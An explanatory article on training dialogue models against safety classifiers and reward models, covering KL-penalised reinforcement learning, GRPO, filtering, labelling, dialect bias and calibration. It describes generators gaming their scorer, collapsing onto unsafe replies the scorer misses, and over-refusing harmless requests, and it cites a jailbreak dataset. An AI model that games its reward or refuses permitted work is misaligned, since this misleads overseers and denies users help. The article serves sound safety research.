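# Using learned classifiers as reward or feedback signals for the safety training of dialogue models

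## What it means to train a dialogue model on a classifier's judgements

A dialogue model is a language model that writes replies in a conversation. Developers can make it safer by training a second model, or a second function of the same model, to judge its replies, and then using those judgements in training. The dialogue model is called the generator, and the model or function that judges its replies is called the scorer. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue system that combines the two. In 2025, the Qwen Team at Alibaba used a guard model as the scorer. A guard model is a language model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, usually for content moderation.

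*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two replies that the scorer has to tell apart, neither of which is a refusal. The prompt comes from WildJailbreak, a public collection in which many prompts try to get past a model's safety training. It asks how someone might arrange for a grandmother to fall down the stairs and make it look like an accident, and it presents the question as research for a thriller. The original Qwen3-4B model replied with a plot outline that included a rigged staircase, planted clues and a plan for misleading the investigators. After safety training, the same model discussed motive, misdirection and the aftermath for the character, but left out the method.

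Suppose that a generator in training produces both replies and a guard model judges them. A reply judged safe gets a reward of 1, and any other reply gets 0. If the guard model works as intended, the plot outline gets 0 and the other reply gets 1, so the average is 0.5. The training algorithm calculates how each of the generator's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it, about four billion in this model) affects the probability of each reply. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the reply above the average more likely and the reply below it less likely. Over thousands of such steps, on many different requests, this changes how the generator tends to reply, without anyone having to write an example answer.

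### Why predicting text copies unsafe text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, it draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to reduce a loss:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | text so far)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next, and it doesn't measure the text's effect on a reader. Suppose an opening occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, followed by an insult 200 times and by something harmless 800 times. If p is the model's probability for the insult, the loss on these passages is −200 log p − 800 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.2. A perfectly trained model therefore produces the insult one time in five, and a larger model with more data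 gets closer to that rate rather than to zero. Thoppilan and colleagues give the same explanation for why size alone did little for LaMDA's safety, noting that its corpus "contains both safe and unsafe examples".

Later work assumes this effect. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) attributes toxic and biased output to web-scale training data. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) compares its method against an upper bound for unsafe generation, obtained by continuing to train OLMo, an open language model, with the ordinary prediction loss on a mix that included Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter.

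Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how much it can change a model's output. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then continues with stray facts and fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through fine-tuning and later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, uses the same prediction loss as pretraining and changes only the text. It can show the generator good replies to imitate but, unlike a score, it cannot directly mark a reply as one to avoid.

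### Classifiers, thresholds and errors

A classifier sorts inputs into a small number of classes, usually by first computing a probability. For example, it might give a reply a 0.7 probability of being unsafe. A threshold turns that probability into a decision, so this reply fails at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.8. A false positive is a harmless reply that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful reply that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

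The right threshold depends on whose standard the classifier is supposed to apply. The Qwen guard model has a middle label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores for both modes. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that get flagged, and a perfect score is 100. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, their largest model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same model does better in loose mode, scoring 81.3 against 68.8 in strict mode. The order reverses because the people who labelled the two datasets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

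A false negative does more damage in training than in moderation, where it lets one bad reply through. In training, it rewards the dialogue model for the bad reply, which makes similar replies more likely. False positives penalise harmless replies, and enough of them cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a policy, which is the rule for choosing actions. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. For a dialogue model, the policy is the model itself, the action is a whole reply, and the reward is the classifier's score.

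The analogy fails at one point. The thermostat's reward depends on the actual temperature, whereas the dialogue model's reward comes from another learned model, which has errors of its own, and hard training on a score tends to find them (gaming, in the usual term). Developers therefore rarely maximise the score alone. They maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to request x, π is the generator in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over replies that the generator now writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The factor β sets the price of moving away.

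To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model writes the plot outline 80% of the time, for a reward of 0, and the safe reply 20% of the time, for a reward of 1. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the safe reply. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of the safe reply then rises to about 97% at β = 0.2 but only about 40% at β = 1. A strong penalty helps preserve the generator's fluency and general skill, but also some of its unwanted behavior.

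### The training loop

The full procedure has six steps. The Qwen project went through all of them:

1. **Define the unwanted behaviour.** The written policy names eight categories of harmful reply, among them violence, self-harm, disclosure of personal data and copyright violation.
2. **Label examples.** The team assembled more than 1.19 million prompts and replies, some labelled by people. For the rest, several Qwen models voted on the label, and the team checked the votes against a small hand-labelled set.
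3. **Train the scorer.** Fine-tuning turned general Qwen3 models into guard models that output a safety label, a category and, for replies, whether the reply is a refusal.
4. **Score new replies.** Qwen3-4B answered harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and the guard model rated both the final answer and the reasoning that came before it.
5. **Update the generator.** Reinforcement learning raised the probability of replies with high rewards.
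6. **Check the result.** The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Two other models did the safety judging, because a generator trained against one scorer may have learned to satisfy that scorer in particular.

Training a dialogue model on a scorer's judgements is a loop because each update changes what the model writes. A scorer trained on earlier replies may be less accurate on the new ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes the remedy for scorers trained on human preferences, which is to collect fresh human feedback on the updated model's replies, refine the scorer and train again. The scorer also needs to be checked in the meantime. The *SAVeR²* (2026) project, which trains reasoning models on several safety rewards, compared the grades GPT-4o gave during training with human judgements, using raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance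 agreement.

### Where a score can enter

The most cautious use of a score is to select training data. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a frozen copy of a reasoning model answer harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, and benign prompts without it. They discarded every answer that a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, did not label safe, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The score only determines whether a reply is included, so one that narrowly passes counts as much as an excellent one.

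A scorer can also choose among candidate replies. The generator drafts several answers to one request, and the user sees the one that the scorer rates highest. This method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts. LaMDA similarly dropped drafts below a safety threshold before ranking the rest for quality. The highest-rated drafts can also be used for fine-tuning, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. This is another way to select training data.

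Token-level guidance intervenes earlier, while the model is still generating the reply. The scorer rates the text so far, and the system lowers the probability of continuations that score badly, or backs up and tries again. The scorer must therefore judge unfinished sentences, which is harder than judging a finished reply.

Finally, the score can be the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the staircase example. The developer then has to decide how much reward each verdict gets. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives −1.0 for an unsafe reply, +1.25 for a safe one and +2.50 for one that is safe and friendly, so that a refusal with a legal alternative gets a higher reward than a curt refusal. The model that generates the replies also scores them. It checks each reply against ten kinds of harm, with separate instructions for each, and the system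 reads the probabilities it assigns to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

### Changing the generator or filtering its output

Using a classifier to select training data or give rewards changes the generator's weights. Using it to choose among drafts, guide token choices, or screen replies in a finished product, which is the most common use of a guard model, leaves the weights unchanged unless the results are used for training. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) calls guard models "the last line of defense" and finds that they rely on superficial features of the text and are overconfident. These faults let some bad replies through when a guard model is used as a filter, but they affect what the generator learns when the guard model is used in training.

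Zhao and colleagues tried both training and run-time intervention on Qwen3-4B, with another Qwen model judging safety. Before any intervention, 47.5% of its replies to the WildJailbreak test prompts were safe. Reinforcement learning with a reward for both safety and helpfulness raised this to 86.5%. In a separate experiment, they left the weights unchanged and used a token-level guard model to monitor the output, in a system that rolls back unsafe text and retries up to five times. With this system, 85.7% of replies were safe. When the model reasoned at length before answering, training did better, at 83.4% against 72.0%. These results cover one small model and one set of prompts, but they suggest that run-time intervention can come close to retraining when answers are short. Retraining takes a lot of computation once, while the rollback system ran a second model throughout every conversation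 and made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average, or 101 with reasoning.

A filter is easier to correct than a trained model, since an operator can move its threshold without retraining anything. But anyone who downloads an openly released generator can run it without the filter. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain in the downloaded model, though Lee and colleagues note that later fine-tuning for other purposes can erode them.

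### Preference models and safety classifiers

Most of this machinery comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training dialogue models on what people like. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, the developers fine-tune a model on example answers, ask people to compare pairs of its replies, train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the generator against that reward model. If people preferred reply y to reply y′, the reward model adjusts to lower

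−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards appears. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so the reward has no fixed point at which a reply becomes acceptable. If both replies to the staircase question had explained a workable method, the reward model would still have put one of them ahead. The comparisons also mix together whatever moves people to prefer a reply, including its length: Lambert attributes the wordiness of models trained this way partly to raters who like longer answers.

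Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons between replies, a safety classifier judges whether a reply breaks a stated standard, so it can pass or fail both replies in a pair. This is also a weakness, because a bare refusal and a careful, useful answer can get the same mark when neither breaks a rule. The distinction is not always clear, since a developer can ask raters which of two replies is safer and train a reward model on their answers. Reinforcement learning can use scores from either source.

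Many systems combine a helpfulness score with a safety classifier's judgement. In the reward that raised Qwen3-4B to 86.5%, a separate model scores each reply for helpfulness, and that score is the reward unless the guard model labels the reply or the reasoning behind it unsafe. In that case, the reward is at most −10.

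## Why feedback from a learned scorer can make replies safer

In practice, training a generator with a learned scorer usually works better than training it directly on the human judgements the scorer learned from. It is not obvious why. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that passing human judgements through a scorer can lose information about what people want but cannot add any. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce the same model. There are several possible explanations for the scorer's advantage, some much better supported than others.

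### Judging a reply and writing one

Writing a reply requires a model to find one good text among an enormous number of possible texts, while judging a reply only requires it to classify one finished text. A standard example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one may take a very long search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task to show that a model can learn to recognise correct routes without becoming much better at producing them.

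Swamy and colleagues tested whether this difference explains the benefit of a scorer. They trained language models to summarise posts, using human comparisons between pairs of summaries. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, they trained a scorer on the same comparisons, had the model write 25 new summaries of each post, and trained it to favour the highest-scoring summary over the lowest-scoring one. Both versions used the same training algorithm. The version with the scorer won more often when GPT-4o compared the summaries, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of human data.

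A scorer much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a scorer of the generator's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The researchers then removed this difference in difficulty in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, the scorer improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also defined quality as word overlap with a reference summary. A scorer can judge that only if it knows the reference text, and a model that knows the text can write it out. The scorer brought no improvement in this second test.

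These experiments are good evidence that a scorer helps most when judging is easier than writing, but they concern summaries rather than safety. Part of the explanation is also disputed. Swamy and colleagues argue that a scorer built from a generator's own token probabilities does worse because it has to learn the harder task of writing. But in the Hamiltonian cycle experiments, a scorer of this type learned to check routes without learning to generate them.

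### Whether models recognise the harm they write

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) defines a generator-discriminator gap, which is positive when a model can tell which of its own answers are poor. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures something similar in creative writing by having a model choose among several of its own drafts. The chosen draft was better on average than a single draft, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. It was also larger for Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

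Models do not always use their ability to recognise harm while they write. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks, such as processing a text, in which the user had supplied harmful material. Harmful replies fell sharply in every model when the prompt explicitly asked for a safety check first. The models could recognise the material as harmful but often did not do so unless asked. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, likewise found that models answer many disguised requests that they can recognise as harmful. These results count against an argument in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) that self-criticism should be difficult because a model that could see a flaw would not have produced it. That argument assumes that a model uses its ability to judge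 while it writes.

The gap may be small for plainer requests. In *Prefix Probing* (2025), models recognised the harm and still wrote a toxic reply for only about 5% of harmful queries. The evidence from safety tests is also mostly about judging requests, but a scorer used in training usually has to judge replies. The two tasks are nearly the same when a request should always be refused, but they differ for a request like the staircase question, where the scorer has to detect whether the reply contains a workable method.

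### Harms that are hard to judge

Some harms are hard to recognise even in a finished reply. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge replies from GPT-4o-Mini. Some replies concerned violence, self-harm or crime, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with automated decisions about people. They translated each exchange into five languages and checked whether a judge's verdict stayed the same. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

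Four of the six judges scored at least 0.75 for their safety verdicts on violence and similar harms, but none scored above 0.58 on advice and automated decisions. Command-A gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time on advice and automated decisions, but its alpha was only 0.09. A judge that gives nearly every reply the same label will produce matching verdicts whether or not it can tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

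The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies in the advice and decisions group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The disagreement is partly about the rules, and a developer could settle that part by writing them down. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy. An inconsistent judge is still a poor source of rewards, because rewording a reply can change its score without changing its meaning.

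Models can agree with each other about how harmful a reply is and still disagree with people. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), three large models produced similar harmfulness ratings, but their ratings did not match those of students or experts.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests nine models on harmful requests to assistants that perceive the user's surroundings, checking separately whether each model recognised the harm and whether it refused. Seven of the models, all of them open, most often did neither. Gemini-3-flash-preview recognised the harm in 70.7% of the requests but answered half of those. A scorer that recognises harm only as well as the generator could correct many of Gemini's failures, but it could do little for the seven open models. They would need a scorer with better information, such as expert labels or a fuller description of the situation.

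### Getting more from human labels

A scorer can apply a limited number of human judgements to many more replies. For LaMDA, crowdworkers labelled 48,000 dialogue turns for safety. The resulting scorer, together with others trained to judge quality, then rated 2.5 million turns and kept 800,000 for further training. Paying people to read all 2.5 million would have been far more expensive. However, the scorer also repeats its mistakes at that scale. If it wrongly accepts 4% of 2.5 million replies, it lets through 100,000 unsafe ones.

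The scorer can also score the replies that the generator currently produces. Imitation uses replies that someone else wrote or selected, which may not include the generator's typical mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the generator learns from its own new replies, so the scorer has to be accurate on those. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard test set can be misleading if the generator's replies differ from the test replies. People do not label the new replies, so the scorer has to generalise from its old labels, and it may do so wrongly.

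Reinforcement learning can also use bad replies by directly lowering their probability, which imitation cannot do. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the generator writes several replies to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight replies get 1 and two get 0, each good reply gets a value of about +0.58 and each bad one about −1.73. The training step pushes each bad reply down three times as hard as it pushes each good one up. If all eight get the same score, the group provides no training signal.

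It is less clear how much these last two advantages matter. ThinkSafe used neither, because it trained only on accepted replies from a frozen copy of the generator. Yet Lee and colleagues found that on Qwen3-0.6B it produced a safer model than GRPO did, with similar reasoning ability, in about one-seventh of the time. This comparison used one very small model, and ThinkSafe also used an instruction to refuse harmful prompts, but the result shows that selecting good replies can be enough to beat reinforcement learning in some cases.

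A scorer is also useful when the safety rules change. With imitation, people may have to find and rewrite every example answer that breaks the new rules, whereas with a scorer they can update the labels or instructions, retrain the scorer and let the generator produce new replies. Ball and Haupt (2025) say in *Don't Walk the Line* that separate classifiers let organisations keep their safety policies flexible. They cite Constitutional Classifiers, which developers train from written rules so that they can adapt them quickly to new threats.

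### The optimum with a KL penalty

The staircase example relied on a rule for the best policy under a KL penalty: multiply each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale. The rule follows from the objective, and it shows what a scorer can achieve if training works perfectly. Written out over all possible replies y to a request x, where π(y|x) is the generator's probability of writing y, the objective is

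Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The probabilities must add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) handles this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that enforces it. At the maximum, a small change in any reply's probability makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y|x) is zero:

r(x, y) − β(log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) gives

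π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp((λ − β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every reply to a given request. It must therefore be whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, usually written 1/Z(x):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best possible generator, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies y, where exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. For any β above zero, π* is unique.

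*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The reference model is the starting belief about which replies to write, and the scores are the evidence. This interpretation separates the risk that the scores may describe the wrong target from the risk that training may not reach the target they describe.

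### An example with 100 replies

Suppose a generator writes 100 equally likely replies to a set of difficult requests, and 40 of them are unsafe. The scorer catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 36 unsafe replies and 3 safe ones. Discarding every flagged reply leaves 61, of which 4, or 6.6%, are unsafe.

Suppose the developers use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for accepted replies and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each accepted reply by e², or about 7.39, and leaves the others unchanged. The unsafe replies have a total weight of 4 × 7.39 + 36 = 65.6, and the safe ones have 57 × 7.39 + 3 = 424.2, so the unsafe share is 65.6 / 489.7, or 13.4%.

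| Method | Replies the scorer accepts | Replies that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 61% | 40% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 81% | 22.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 92% | 13.4% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 99.6% | 6.9% |
| Filter | 100% | 6.6% |

As β approaches zero, the unsafe share approaches 6.6% but never goes below it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that with a pass/fail reward, the optimum approaches the original generator with its rejected replies removed. All accepted replies have the same score, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of the four unsafe replies that the scorer missed and the 57 safe ones by the same factor.

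With a pass/fail score, even ideal reinforcement learning makes replies no safer than filtering them with the same scorer. Its practical advantage is that the trained generator does not have to write and discard 39 replies to produce 61 acceptable ones.

### When training misses the optimum

The formula treats each reply separately, but a real generator uses the same weights to produce all of them. Training that makes the 36 flagged unsafe replies less likely may also suppress the four the scorer missed, if they are similar, and the generator could then end up safer than the filter.

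The generator could also end up much worse. One that wrote only the four unsafe replies that the scorer misses would get a perfect score, and so would one that always refused, if the scorer accepts refusals. The KL penalty is meant to prevent such extremes, but it weakens as β falls. At β = 0.01, a generator that writes only the four missed replies scores 0.968 after the penalty, while one that stays close to the filtered mixture but produces a flagged reply 3% of the time scores 0.966. If training can reach only these two, the objective favours the first, whose replies are all unsafe. Dymetman notes more generally that when a model cannot represent the ideal mixture, lowering β can push it towards a few accepted replies.

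Random sampling can have a similar effect. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that GRPO without a KL penalty tends to reinforce whichever accepted answers are already common, because they appear in more samples and so are reinforced more often. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and it may disappear. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct answers in theory but does not stop them from drifting at random. This work concerns reasoning problems rather than safety. In safety training, a stock refusal could become more common through the same process, because it suits many requests with almost the same wording.

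Ball and Haupt trained four models with a reward based only on a guard model. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, began to refuse almost everything. Its average harmfulness score fell from 0.27 to 0.01, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 2.13 to 1.40. Refusals were an easy way to get a high reward, although the reward also favoured replies that the guard model confidently judged unsafe. The three larger models became less harmful without becoming less helpful.

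### Graded scores and errors at the top

A graded score can do better than a filter because it distinguishes between accepted replies. In the example, suppose the 57 accepted safe replies score 0.9, the four missed unsafe replies score 0.6, and all flagged replies score 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum is 0.4% unsafe. If the four missed replies score 1.0 instead, the scorer still accepts the same replies but ranks the unsafe ones highest, and the unsafe share rises to 16%, more than twice the filter's.

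Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors among the highest scores matter most. They rank the reference model's replies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and use the rank as the score. The optimal generator weights a reply with rank u in proportion to exp(u/β). At β = 0.2, the top tenth of replies receives about 40% of the probability and the bottom tenth only 0.4%. A scorer can therefore misorder the worst replies with little effect, but mistakes among the best ones change much of what the generator writes. In their calculations, a scorer that ranked only the top 10% correctly still came close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the reference model.

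They also tested the idea in training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply. GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by looking for differences between paired replies, and a smaller model checked the generator's replies against them. On one set of general prompts, the generator's win rate against Qwen3-8B was 33.5% with rubrics based on one pair of good replies, 36.8% with one pair of excellent replies, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent replies. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the figures measure how well the rubrics captured that model's preferences rather than people's. For a safety scorer, the corresponding training examples would be replies that all look acceptable, some with a harmful detail that is easy to miss.

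## Building the scorer: labels, model and output

Building a scorer starts with a definition of an unsafe reply, because labellers who aren't given one will apply their own. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

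Finer categories give the developer more information, but they also overlap more. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and annotators were not always consistent in choosing categories. A classifier trained on these labels separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy but was worse at classifying severity, with F1 scores of 81 for moderate harm, 67 for severe harm and 49 for minor harm. The low score for minor harm matters in training because these replies are the closest to acceptable ones. If the scorer misclassifies them as safe, they can end up among the highest-scoring replies, where errors affect the generator most.

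The definition can also depend on the product. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules for five settings. The rules for a game developer allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Those for an Arab book publisher forbid any mention of alcoholic drinks. A scorer with one fixed definition would be wrong for at least one of these customers.

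### Who does the labelling

LaMDA's safety labels came from crowdworkers. Ji and colleagues had more than 28 annotators label data with an AI model, and they report that this made the labels more consistent than those in an earlier dataset, BeaverTails. WildGuardMix is another common source of training data. GPT-4 labelled its roughly 87,000 training examples, which are largely synthetic, and people labelled its 1,725 test examples.

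AI labellers also need rules, and applying a long list of them takes a lot of compute. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 draft 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of replies, they chose the five rules on which an AI judge scored the two replies most differently, giving some extra weight to rules relevant to the request. They labelled the reply with the higher average score on those five rules as preferred. They then trained a smaller model to pick the five rules, so the judge did not have to apply all 100 to every new pair.

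Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choosing the largest differences preserves the most information about the true preference. But a large difference can also mean that the judge has badly misread one of the replies. Still, the resulting reward model, with 8 billion weights, had the highest safety score in January 2025 on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models give the better of two replies a higher score.

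Labels can also teach a classifier to penalise a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as they were to flag other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its dialect, so part of the bias came from how people labelled the tweets.

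Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that the bias can carry over to the generator. When they applied several methods of reducing toxic output, the models became worse at handling African American English than at handling the English of white speakers. The methods had picked up accidental associations in the toxicity data, such as between a dialect and the label "toxic".

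These studies predate today's dialogue models, but the problem persists. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and they frequently scored the mainstream version higher. A developer can check for this before training by scoring the same replies in several dialects.

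### Whose replies to label

The scorer must judge the generator's own replies, but most public datasets contain replies from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures how much this matters for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The researchers trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of those prompts had replies from Pythia rather than other models. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, stood in for human judges.

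| Prompts with the generator's own replies | Accuracy on the generator's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A public test made of other models' replies would have favoured the reward model in the first row, which was the least accurate on the replies it would score during training. The reward model trained on a mix with 75% Pythia replies was nearly as accurate on Pythia's replies as the one trained on 100%, and it lost little accuracy on other models' replies.

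A guard model's performance also varies with the chat model that wrote the replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models on replies from ten chat models. The original Llama-Guard's F1 score ranged from 44.4 on replies from Llama 2 to 74.6 on replies from Koala. Part of this range may arise because some chat models gave unsafe replies more often than others, which also affects F1.

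The replies should also differ from each other, or the scorer will learn little from the labels. Ji and colleagues generated one reply to each prompt at normal settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. They then discarded garbled replies and kept the least similar of the rest.

### Single labels and comparisons

A labeller can judge one reply at a time or compare two. For single labels, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy. If p is the scorer's probability that a reply is safe, and s is 1 for a reply labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe, then

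loss = −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

A scorer that gives a reply a 0.9 probability of being safe has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 if the reply is safe and 2.30 if it is unsafe. Like the prediction loss in pretraining, this loss is lowest on average when the probabilities match the actual frequencies. But a large model can fit its training labels almost perfectly and then give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 on new replies.

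For comparisons, the usual reward-model loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the reply the labeller preferred. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

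The cross-entropy and Bradley-Terry losses are closely related. A classifier usually computes a score r and sets p = σ(r), so the cross-entropy for a safe reply is −log σ(r). This is the Bradley-Terry loss for preferring that reply to an imaginary one whose score is always 0. The score of 0 gives the classifier a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe replies, which comparisons between real replies don't provide.

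Ji and colleagues collected both kinds of label, and had annotators compare replies both on helpfulness and harmlessness separately and in one overall judgment. In one example, a request asks about obtaining effective poisons, and one reply starts to explain while the other refuses. When annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they rate the first reply as more helpful and the second as safer. When they make one overall comparison, they prefer the refusal. The overall comparison is simpler, but it builds the annotators' trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness into the scorer. Separate comparisons let the developer train two scorers and decide later how to weight them.

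### A separate model or a shared one

LaMDA used one model both to write replies and to score them. This saves memory because the developer runs one model instead of two. But the scorer then lacks whatever information the generator lacks, and each training step also changes the scorer unless the developer freezes a copy.

A separate scorer can be much larger than the generator. Lee and colleagues used a guard model with 8 billion weights to train generators with as few as 0.6 billion. A developer can also replace the scorer without changing the generator.

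The best scorer depends on the generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also compares four public reward models as scorers for several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. No single reward model gave the largest gain in ArmoRM's ratings for every generator. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, produced the largest increase in its own ratings, but ArmoRM's ratings did not improve to match. Developers choosing a scorer should therefore test the candidates on replies from their own generator, as well as looking at public rankings.

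### Turning a guard model's verdict into a reward

A guard model gives its verdict as a word, usually "safe" or "unsafe", but the probabilities behind that word contain more information. Lee and colleagues used them as the reward when they trained a model with GRPO for comparison with ThinkSafe:

reward = P("safe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

If the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities removes the effect of the other words and keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The reward also equals σ(z_safe − z_unsafe), where σ is the sigmoid function and the two z values are logits, the raw scores from which a language model calculates its probabilities. Some models split their probability between variants such as "safe" and "Safe", and Jiang and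 colleagues add the variants' probabilities together before calculating the reward.

A reward of 0.75 is only meaningful if the guard model's probabilities are. Liu and colleagues checked nine guard models on 12 datasets. They calculated each verdict's confidence from the same two probabilities, sorted the verdicts into bins by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

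ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. A guard model that is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 80% of the time has a calibration error of 15 percentage points.

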